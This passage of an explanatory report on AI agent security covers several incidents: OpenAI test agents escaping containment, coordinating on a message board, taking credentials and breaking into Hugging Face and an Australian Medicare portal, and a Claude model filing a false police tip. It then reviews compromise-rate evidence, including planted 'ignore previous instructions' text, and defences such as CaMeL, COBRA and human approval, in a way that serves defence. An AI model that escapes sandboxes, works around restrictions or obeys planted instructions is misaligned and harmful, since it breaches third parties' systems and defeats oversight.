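The alert of 19 July came 54 days after agents first reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI had several warnings in that time, but the people who received them did not connect them. The team that noticed the message board in late May did not trigger a wider response. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to agents using the board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance.

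On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its own agents had stored.

OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

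### The Medicare portal and a false police tip

OpenAI found another break-in only when it searched its records. On 19 June, an internal agent without the usual product safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

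OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but it did not notify the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff did not look at it until about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

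OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He still called the breach "unacceptable" (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*) and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

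Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that the company's agents took on real websites. The agents ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

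In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police replied that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The practical harm was small, as Anthropic says, but only because the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

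### Conditions the cases share

OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents from each other and from the internet, but it connected them all to a package service that was itself online. Through that service, the agents could communicate with each other and reach the internet. Shared infrastructure also contributed to four earlier cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration left supposedly offline agents connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

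Standing access made the damage worse. The agents at OpenAI started with a shared credential and later found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Replit's agent had access to a live database it didn't need for development work, and Kiro reportedly had an engineer's broad permissions.

Many of the agents also had no acceptable way to give up. One of OpenAI's earliest warning signs came from a spreadsheet task that depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent in the Medicare case moved to a second target when the first resisted. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they used more reasoning effort, so a larger reasoning budget for an impossible task increased the risk.

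People recognised the failures much more slowly than the agents caused them. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The organisations involved took days or months to understand what had happened.

These conditions probably raise the risk, but we can't tell from these cases by how much, because such cases come to light only when something goes wrong. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July tests never used the message board.

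### What the cases can show about customers' agents

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an "outlier scenario", and the agents did differ from those its customers use. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, without the product safeguards, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. In preliminary experiments, adding the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold, but OpenAI measured this on ExploitGym, the test that had gone wrong, and not on customers' work. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, so the behaviour was not confined to the research model.

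Customers' agents may be riskier in other ways. They often have legitimate access to the internet, email and live databases, so they can do damage without first escaping containment. Few customers could search billions of old runs for an unnoticed break-in.

The companies also influence much of what outsiders can check. OpenAI chose the dates that the independent investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on a list of questions, which left out the extent of the security damage and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain by inventing embarrassing incidents, so their admissions are good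 evidence that the incidents occurred. If another developer has reported no incidents, that is much weaker evidence that its agents behaved better, because the developer may not have looked.

Disclosures rarely include the number of runs that went well, but Anthropic reported finding three break-ins among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. That makes four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work. Neither rate applies to a customer's agent, which runs with product safeguards but may have permission to use the internet all day.

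## Scans, incident records, surveys and forecasts of how often agents are compromised

Anthropic could calculate how often its test runs ended in a break-in because it had kept the transcripts. Nobody has transcripts for all the agents that customers run, so outsiders have to estimate how often those agents are compromised from visible evidence such as installations reachable from the public internet, add-ons in open marketplaces, planted text on web pages, news reports and companies' answers to surveys.

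### Agents that anyone can reach

Security firms scan the internet by sending requests to public addresses and checking the replies. They can easily recognise OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform, because its control panel is a web page with a distinctive title. By default, only the user's own machine can open that page, but many owners have put it online. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that another firm, SecurityScorecard, had found 28,663 addresses by 9 February and judged 12,812 of them open to remote takeover.

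Three days later the same firm had counted more than 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). Constantinescu notes that lower counts had appeared on the same day, so much of the jump probably came from a scan that was still running, not from new installations. Counts still differed widely in March. An executive at Cato Networks, a security company, searched Censys during a conference interview and got almost 500,000, according to Claw Times. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives 63,070 for 31 March, counting only machines that had answered a probe that day. The larger figure may include machines that had since gone offline or changed address.

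Even a perfect count would measure how many agents are exposed to attack, not how many have been compromised. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that 549 of the first 28,663 installations SecurityScorecard counted, or 2%, correlated with earlier data breaches. Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* puts the figure in the later count at over 53,000 of 135,000, or 39%. Neither share is a rate of agent compromise, because a breach could have involved the same address before anyone installed OpenClaw there.

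Attackers look for these machines. A decoy server run by a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center logged 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw, Claude or similar names between 10 March and 13 April 2026. Scans cannot detect an email assistant that runs on its supplier's servers, because it has no public control panel to find.

### Malicious skills, and merely risky ones

Audits of skills have produced figures from 0.16% to 85%, mainly because they measured different things. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, for privileged actions such as running commands or reading credentials. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected the verdicts of the marketplaces' own scanners. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security weaknesses, intentional or not. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026),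 in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for deliberate abuse and ran the suspect skills to confirm it.

| What the audit asked | Share of skills | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Does the skill refer to privileged actions? | 85% | Xiong and Zhang |
| Does ClawHub's scanning call it suspicious? | 46.8% | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| Does it contain a security weakness? | 26.1% | *Agent Skills in the Wild* |
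| Does it do something malicious when run? | 0.16% | Liu and colleagues |

The last figure has the strongest evidence. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and used pattern matching to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake passwords as bait and recorded what it did. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved oddly and found 157 to be malicious, all of which the registries removed. The true share was probably higher, because the team tested only skills that matched a pattern and ran each for at most 60 seconds. *MalSkills* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. Its tool flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of the total.

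Scanners flag many more skills than that because harmless ones also run commands and read passwords. In a test in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. If those rates held for 100,000 skills of which 160 were malicious, the scanner would catch 146 of them and raise about 55,000 false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues checked 2,887 flagged cases against the software projects the skills came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That widely quoted percentage is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills.

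Scanners also miss things. The three scanners on ClawHub disagreed about 38% of the skills they all covered. Xiong and Zhang compared them with human judgement on a small pool of skills. Of the skills that human reviewers thought deserved a closer look, the best scanner caught 61% and the worst caught 22%.

Some of the variation is real, though. Koi Security's finding that 12% of ClawHub skills were malicious in early February came from a different marketplace, during an attack. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86% of them told the user to install a fake prerequisite. In Liu and colleagues' sample, one actor had made 54% of the malicious skills. A single attacker can thus multiply the rate within days, and a clean-up can cut it as quickly. The total number of skills also changes quickly. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's statement in March that one campaign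 had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 skills there on 9 March, of which 800 would be about 4%.

A user who installed ten skills at random would have a 1.6% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at Liu and colleagues' rate and a 72% chance at Koi's. Users' actual risk depends on which skills they choose, and the top tenth of ClawHub skills received 47% of all downloads. An audit weighted by installations would be more useful, but Xiong and Zhang found the public install counts too incomplete to use.

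### Planted instructions on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". More than half the matches were false alarms, such as articles about prompt injection. After checking the matches, the researchers counted 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

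Site operators had planted 81% of these instructions themselves. Many wanted to stop AI programs from copying their content, to detect the programs or to waste their time, and the most common instruction told the model to return random numbers. Others promoted a product or a person. The researchers then had 13 models summarise pages with planted instructions. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but compliance fell to about 1% or less when they also received the page's structure.

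An agent that read 100 random pages a day would come across one of these instructions about every three and a half years. Even if it obeyed 8% of them, it would obey one only about every 42 years, and would probably do something silly rather than harmful. This is reassuring about casual browsing, but not about targeted attacks, in which an attacker puts the text where a particular agent will read it, often in an email or a bug report. The attacker may also avoid the usual phrases, as in EchoLeak.

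Google ran a similar search and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks, search-engine manipulation and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly crude. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers. Neither search covered email, and Google's left out most social media.

### The review in which 11% "survived"

In June 2026, Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* reported that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document. Netskope, a security vendor, gave the complementary figure in *89% of AI Agents Are One Bad Document Away From Being Weaponized*. Both articles draw on *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), a review of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. The reviewers scored each product's default settings from public documents and published security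 research, without sending hostile documents to the agents.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that each agent gets a score from 1 to 10 for attack surface, which reflects how many ways an attacker could reach it and how serious they are. The agent also gets up to 3 points for each of five kinds of defence, such as isolation and monitoring, for a maximum of 15. The 11% are agents that scored at least 5 for attack surface and at least 7 for defences. Another 33% also scored at least 7 for defences but below 5 for attack surface, so the headlines count a third of the agents as failures even though they are well defended and harder to reach.

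A separate finding was that nearly all the agents could read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. Neelou and colleagues infer from this that one hostile document could compromise almost any of them. That is a fair warning about what is possible, but it is not a measured success rate. The attack tests described earlier show how much that rate depends on the model and its safeguards.

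The scoring also depends on what researchers and vendors have published. A defence described only by its vendor can earn at most two of the three points, and a published attack raises a product's attack-surface score. Limiting credit for unproven claims is sensible, but counting published attacks can make a heavily studied product look worse than an obscure one. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) calls the assessment independent, and it had contributors from NIST, Cisco and other organisations, but Adversa AI, which leads the project, is an agent-security company. The review is most useful for comparing the protections that products come with. It also reports that confirmed real-world compromises cluster in the software supply chain, whereas most elaborate hijackings come from laboratories.

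### Incident records that mix targets and tools

The OECD's AI incident monitor collects incidents from news articles. These are probably only a subset of all incidents, according to the OECD's own *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In 2025 the monitor added about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, while the separate AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total. Both cover every kind of AI harm, so neither figure shows how many agents were compromised.

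Incident records are hard to count by title, because some titles suggest attacks on agents that the entries don't describe. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) is based on an article about a report in which 32% of organisations had breaches related to APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The OECD's explanation adds that the article describes no specific AI incident. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) is about attackers who use AI as a tool, which they can do, for example by cloning a voice, without compromising anyone's agent. AI is also the attackers' tool in the fastest-growing group of incidents reported by TIME, malicious uses such as scams and disinformation, which have risen eightfold since 2022.

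Vulnerability databases have a different limitation, because they record flaws and not attacks. Techzine reports three high-severity advisories for OpenClaw, all with public code for exploiting them. Such a flaw may have thousands of victims or none. Microsoft said EchoLeak had none. A product may also have a long list of flaws because researchers have examined it closely.

The annual breach reports have larger samples, but they too are mostly about AI as a tool for attackers. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches in 2025 began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, and warned that AI helps them exploit flaws faster. Reuters reported the finding under the headline *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026), but the 31% includes software flaws of every kind. Verizon's section on AI, written with Anthropic's help, covers 793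 threat actors who used AI, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap*.

### What organisations report

IBM's yearly study of data breaches is more useful because it separates attacks on AI from attacks that use AI. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations studied had a breach that targeted "AI models or applications", and that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. The two figures cannot be added together because they measure different things.

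All 602 organisations in IBM's study had suffered a breach, so the 20% is the share of breached organisations whose AI was attacked, not the share of all organisations. About 2% of all organisations would have a breach aimed at their AI in a given year if a tenth had a breach of any kind, or about 7% if a third did. IBM's wording covers any AI model or application, including chatbots that cannot take actions, so the share with a compromised agent must be lower by an unknown amount.

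According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the breaches often had ordinary causes, such as compromised interfaces and badly configured cloud services. Of the organisations whose AI was attacked, 92% lacked proper access controls for it. That doesn't show that the missing controls caused the breaches, because only 40% of all the organisations in the study used such controls. IBM sells security products and advertises some of them beside these results, so it has a reason to emphasise the alarming figures, though that is no reason to think it invented them.

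Other surveys measure worry. Tech Times cites one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 92% of security professionals were concerned about the impact of AI agents. People can reasonably worry about something that has not yet happened to them, so this figure is almost no evidence of how often agents are compromised.

### Forecasts without numbers

Most published forecasts of attacks on agents give a direction but no probability or date, which makes them hard to score. Google predicted in April 2026 that planted instructions would soon become more common and more sophisticated, because agents were becoming more valuable targets and attackers were automating their work. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. This fits Google's prediction but is weak evidence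 that there are more victims.

Older warnings have a mixed record. Greshake and colleagues described hidden instructions on web pages in 2023, and thousands of pages now contain them, though most are pranks or attempts to keep AI programs away. The self-replicating attacks that researchers first built in 2024 have caused no known large outbreak. Extrapolating from current trends has been less accurate. Constantinescu wrote in February that OpenClaw's footprint was expanding at an alarming rate, but by the end of March, according to CyberDesserts, exposure had fallen sharply from its February peak.

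MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, uses the maturity of an attack as a stand-in for its likelihood, so a technique that criminals have used ranks above one that exists only in theory. This helps a company decide what to fix first, but it doesn't yield a yearly rate. Neelou and colleagues add that readers should treat "lab-demonstrated" as "a forecast, not an all-clear". For attacks on AI developers, RAND defines security levels by which attackers each should stop, but doesn't estimate how often those attackers will try.

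### The missing denominator

Calculating how often agents are compromised requires the number of agents in use, the number of attacks attempted and the number that succeed. Nobody publishes all three for the same group of agents. The Decoder reported both attempts and successes for Gray Swan's 2025 contest, but the organisers had invited people to attack. Coinlive describes a 30-day study of 127 agents in real use, in which 4,782 operations were blocked. That is more than one per agent per day, but some may have been the agents' own mistakes rather than attacks.

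The compromised release of the coding tool Cline was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline replaced it, and the tool has more than five million installations. The share of users affected depends heavily on the missing numbers. The table shows that share under different assumptions, supposing this was the only such incident in a year.

| Assumptions | Users affected | Users at risk | Yearly rate |
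|---|---|---|---|
| Four downloads per user; every installation at risk | 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.02% |
| One download per user; every installation at risk | 4,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.08% |
| One download per user; only a tenth of installations at risk | 4,000 | 500,000 | 0.8% |
| As in the row above, plus nine unnoticed compromises for each known one | 40,000 | 500,000 | 8% |

The highest rate is 400 times the lowest, even though none of the assumptions behind them is absurd. The attack affected only Cline's command-line program, not its editor extensions, and the number of command-line users is unknown. The factor for unnoticed compromises is a guess. A stricter definition of compromise would bring the rate to zero, because nobody has shown that the attacker used the software he installed.

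Cline was also chosen as an example because somebody attacked it. If nine other tools of the same size had no incident that year, the average rate across all ten would be a tenth of each figure in the table, or 0.002% to 0.8%.

For an ordinary, maintained agent, the public data are compatible with a yearly chance of compromise from about one in 50,000 to several percent. The upper end is a judgement, not a calculated limit. Rates of tens of percent seem unlikely for products with millions of users, because even if only a modest share of attacks were noisy, they would produce a great many victims. Users can notice such attacks quickly, as one did within about two hours of the s1ngularity attack. Unnoticed thefts could still make the true rate higher than the observed one. The risk could be far higher for an outdated OpenClaw installation with its control panel on the public internet.

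Companies that host agents could narrow this range considerably. They know how many agents they run and how many suspected attacks their filters stop, and they could estimate how many attacks get through by having people investigate a random sample of sessions.

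## Tests of designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

A company can limit the damage from hijacked agents without knowing how often attackers will hijack them. Training makes hijacks rarer, but engineers also assume that someone will eventually fool the model, so they design the software around it to let a hijacked agent do little harm.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters can't replace limits on what an agent can do, because the most effective injections now resemble ordinary office deception. In 2025, outside researchers reported an injection email that read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and worked in half of the tests against ChatGPT. Recognising such an email is as hard as recognising a lie, and filters often lack the context to do it.

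### Least privilege and the lethal trifecta

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the underlying rules in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The best known, least privilege, gives each program only the access its task requires. They also advised designers to check every request for access and refuse it unless a rule allows it. Recent defences for agents apply these rules through a reference monitor, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). A reference monitor, an idea from 1972, is a small piece of ordinary software that checks every action and that the program it supervises cannot skip or alter.

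Least privilege is hard to apply to an email assistant because its task changes with every request. It may need only the calendar for one request and the payment system for the next. A company that grants access for every possible task gives the assistant access to nearly everything, so designers also look for especially dangerous combinations of access.

In 2025 Willison named one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The email assistant has all three, since it can search the mailbox, read strangers' messages and send replies. If even one were missing, a stranger's email couldn't make the assistant send out private mail.

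Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which could read messages only from trusted senders, although a trusted colleague's account may be hijacked. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which is safe but of little use to the employee. Or it could read everything but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

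The last option keeps most of the assistant's value but depends on the person doing the checking. The rule also doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or a false summary that misleads the employee. Most products don't yet follow it by default. In Neelou and colleagues' review of 100 agents, nearly all had all three parts of the trifecta.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), enforces such limits within a single task. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a request like "find Bob's address in the team's messages and tell him the meeting is at three".

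1. The planning model reads the employee's request, but none of the messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. The reading model receives the messages and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't carry out an instruction hidden in the messages.
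4. The interpreter stores the address with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the action and these records and then allows or denies it.

The attacker can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished it before anyone fetched the messages. But he could still plant a message with a false address for Bob, and the unchanged program would then send the text to the attacker. To guard against this, a policy can use the records in step 4 to refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted message, or to ask the employee first.

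CaMeL thus restores what Hardy's compiler had and an ordinary agent lacks, an identifiable line of code behind each action.

Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's main results on AgentDojo, the benchmark of 97 everyday tasks. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and it blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and token use roughly determines the cost.

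CaMeL was not designed to stop every attack. A planted document can still make the reading model produce a false summary. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels, which reveal a secret through the program's behaviour instead of its output. In one, the attacker triggers an error and uses whether the program stops to infer something about data he can't see.

### Later designs

A policy in CaMeL examines one action at a time, but a sequence of actions can be unsafe even when each one looks harmless, as Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the planning model's entire program before it runs. Their software maps the paths the program might take and checks each one against rules such as "never cut off a computer before someone has approved it". If a path breaks a rule, the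 model gets a description of that path and tries again. The map includes some paths the program could never take, so the check will reject some safe plans.

CaMeL's protection weakens when agents give each other instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team in which a coordinator asked one agent for job applicants' details and told a second agent to email a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately. But the coordinator pasted the summary, which contained an attacker's text, into its instruction to the second agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request. The second agent then emailed the applicants' data to the attacker as well as the colleague.

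Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with separate channels. The rate without CaMeL varied widely between models. It was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, but 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Recent models already resist nearly all the attacks on a fixed list, so such a design has little left to prevent. Its value lies in holding up against attacks that aren't on any list, which this test didn't measure.

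Agents that control a screen are harder to protect this way, because the planning model can't see the screen and has to foresee every login page and pop-up. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found that plans for such tasks averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use.

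The branches also made possible a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker chooses which part of the plan runs without adding anything to it. For example, most plans include a step for closing cookie notices because the notices are so common. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed plan made almost no difference against this trick. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against one with a fixed plan. The researchers then built COBRA, which checks the web request that a click produces, since the click itself reveals little about its effect. For each branch, the planner lists in advance which sites the agent may contact. If a description of the site is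 available, the planner also lists the permitted operations and values.

None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and the agent completed 97% as many tasks as it did without COBRA. The same team designed both the test and the defence, but COBRA also stopped 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four benchmarks published by others. COBRA doesn't check actions that send no web request, such as deleting a file on the user's computer.

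### Labels instead of a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, a design by Microsoft researchers that is similar to CaMeL but more flexible. The planner may read a stranger's text if it needs to, but the software then labels everything the planner produces as untrusted and restricts what the planner may do next.

Labels can also record who may read something. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's assistant answers his mail. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about sales. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

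{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore stops the assistant from sending the reply to Marco without approval. No attacker is involved in this case, so the check catches honest mistakes as well as attacks.

Progent, from another group, checks each tool call against rules that a model writes and ordinary code enforces, without changing the agent's plan. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that the tailored attack may have been weak. They also sell agent-security tools built on the same principle.

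That test was one of few in which the attacker knew the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, most of the 12 defences failed against such attacks, but those defences were meant to make a model recognise malicious text. An attacker who faces fixed rules has to reach his goal through actions the rules permit, which is probably harder. Narisetty and colleagues wrote in June that nobody had yet tested these designs as severely.

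*INFUSE* (2026) reports less favourable results for simplified versions of Progent and CaMeL's core idea, adapted to agents that run commands on a computer. Nine of its ten measurements showed no clear drop in the attack success rate. The paper limits this conclusion to its own versions. The results suggest that a sound principle can fail when implemented hastily, especially if the agent has a command line, because one permitted tool can then do almost anything.

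### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

Conventional controls work whether or not the agent has a special planner. A sandbox limits which files and systems the agent can reach after it receives a malicious email or package, though it doesn't stop either from arriving. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which works inside the operating system. When the agent starts a forbidden process or connection, Argus blocks it and lets the agent carry on. Across four models, Argus lowered task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points, far less than CaMeL did.

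Sandboxes fail mainly through the openings people leave in them. OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through a package service that their sandbox included by design. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns customers not to assume that a harness provides isolation, because isolation depends on the environment the harness runs in.

Limits on outgoing connections remove the third part of the trifecta, so a hijacked agent may find the secret but has nowhere to send it. COBRA's results are the best measurement of this so far. OpenAI's Safe Url check in ChatGPT looks for information from the conversation in outgoing web addresses. If it finds any, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way.

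An attacker can still get data out through an approved address, as in EchoLeak and PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork. A list of permitted sites is therefore weaker than a list of permitted operations on each site, though the list of operations takes much more work to write.

### Credentials, identities and packages

Short-lived credentials make a stolen key less useful. A token that expired within the hour, for example, would have been useless to Cline's attacker. OpenAI advises companies to issue a separate credential for each task and resource, and to keep long-lived ones in a separate service that never exposes them to the model, so that an attacker who hijacks the agent can't make it reveal them.

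Expiry doesn't help against an attacker as fast as the AI agent that broke into AWS's decoy server, and it doesn't remove instructions planted in agents' memories, as in AgentCorruption. OpenAI also points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are different operations. A stopped agent may leave behind a valid token, and an agent may keep running after its token is revoked.

If an agent has its own identity instead of using an employee's, investigators can tell which of them acted, and administrators can block the agent without locking out the employee. But a separate identity limits damage only if its permissions are narrow, unlike those of AWS's original default role.

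A company also can't use narrow permissions to specify everything it means by a task. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract. The company would need a rule about new commitments as well as one about payments.

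Vetting packages and skills helps guard against supply-chain attacks. OpenAI recommends that companies use skills they own and have reviewed rather than downloads from open marketplaces. The audits of ClawHub showed that automatic scanners miss many bad skills and flag many harmless ones. Vetting also has to continue after approval, because the malicious versions of Nx and Cline came from projects that developers already trusted. COBRA stores a digital fingerprint of each approved tool description and requests approval again if the description changes. That would catch malicious instructions added to the description later, but not a change to a remote tool server's code that leaves the description the same.

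### Human approval

A person who must approve an agent's actions can stop almost any harmful one, however the attacker hijacked the agent, if the person notices that something is wrong. Microsoft writes that requiring approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and takes away the autonomy that makes agents useful. Meta also says its rule can fail when users blindly confirm a warning.

If an assistant asks for approval 40 times each working day and meets one real attack a year, the employee sees about 10,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. Few people would still be reading carefully after that many. The attacker can also write his text to make the request look routine.

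One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted how many approvals an agent needs if it asks only when its labels can't show that an action is safe. On AgentDojo, basic labels cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. A new design, Prudentia, also gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can avoid unnecessary requests. Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9, and it needed none on WASP, a test of web browsing.

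Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but if the user overlooks a malicious task, the agent carries it out with the rest.

The study assumes that people approve correctly and counts only how often the agent asks, so it doesn't show how many attacks a tired employee would let through. Even if Prudentia nearly halved the requests in the example above, more than 5,000 harmless ones would remain for each attack. The content of the request probably matters too. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect and its destination, since "allow email access?" gives the employee nothing to check.

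### What strict limits cost

The main objection to these designs is that they take away an agent's generality, and customers buy general-purpose agents so they don't have to specify every step. CaMeL can handle "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" because the planner can write the condition in advance, but it can't handle "do whatever this email asks" because only the email contains the steps.

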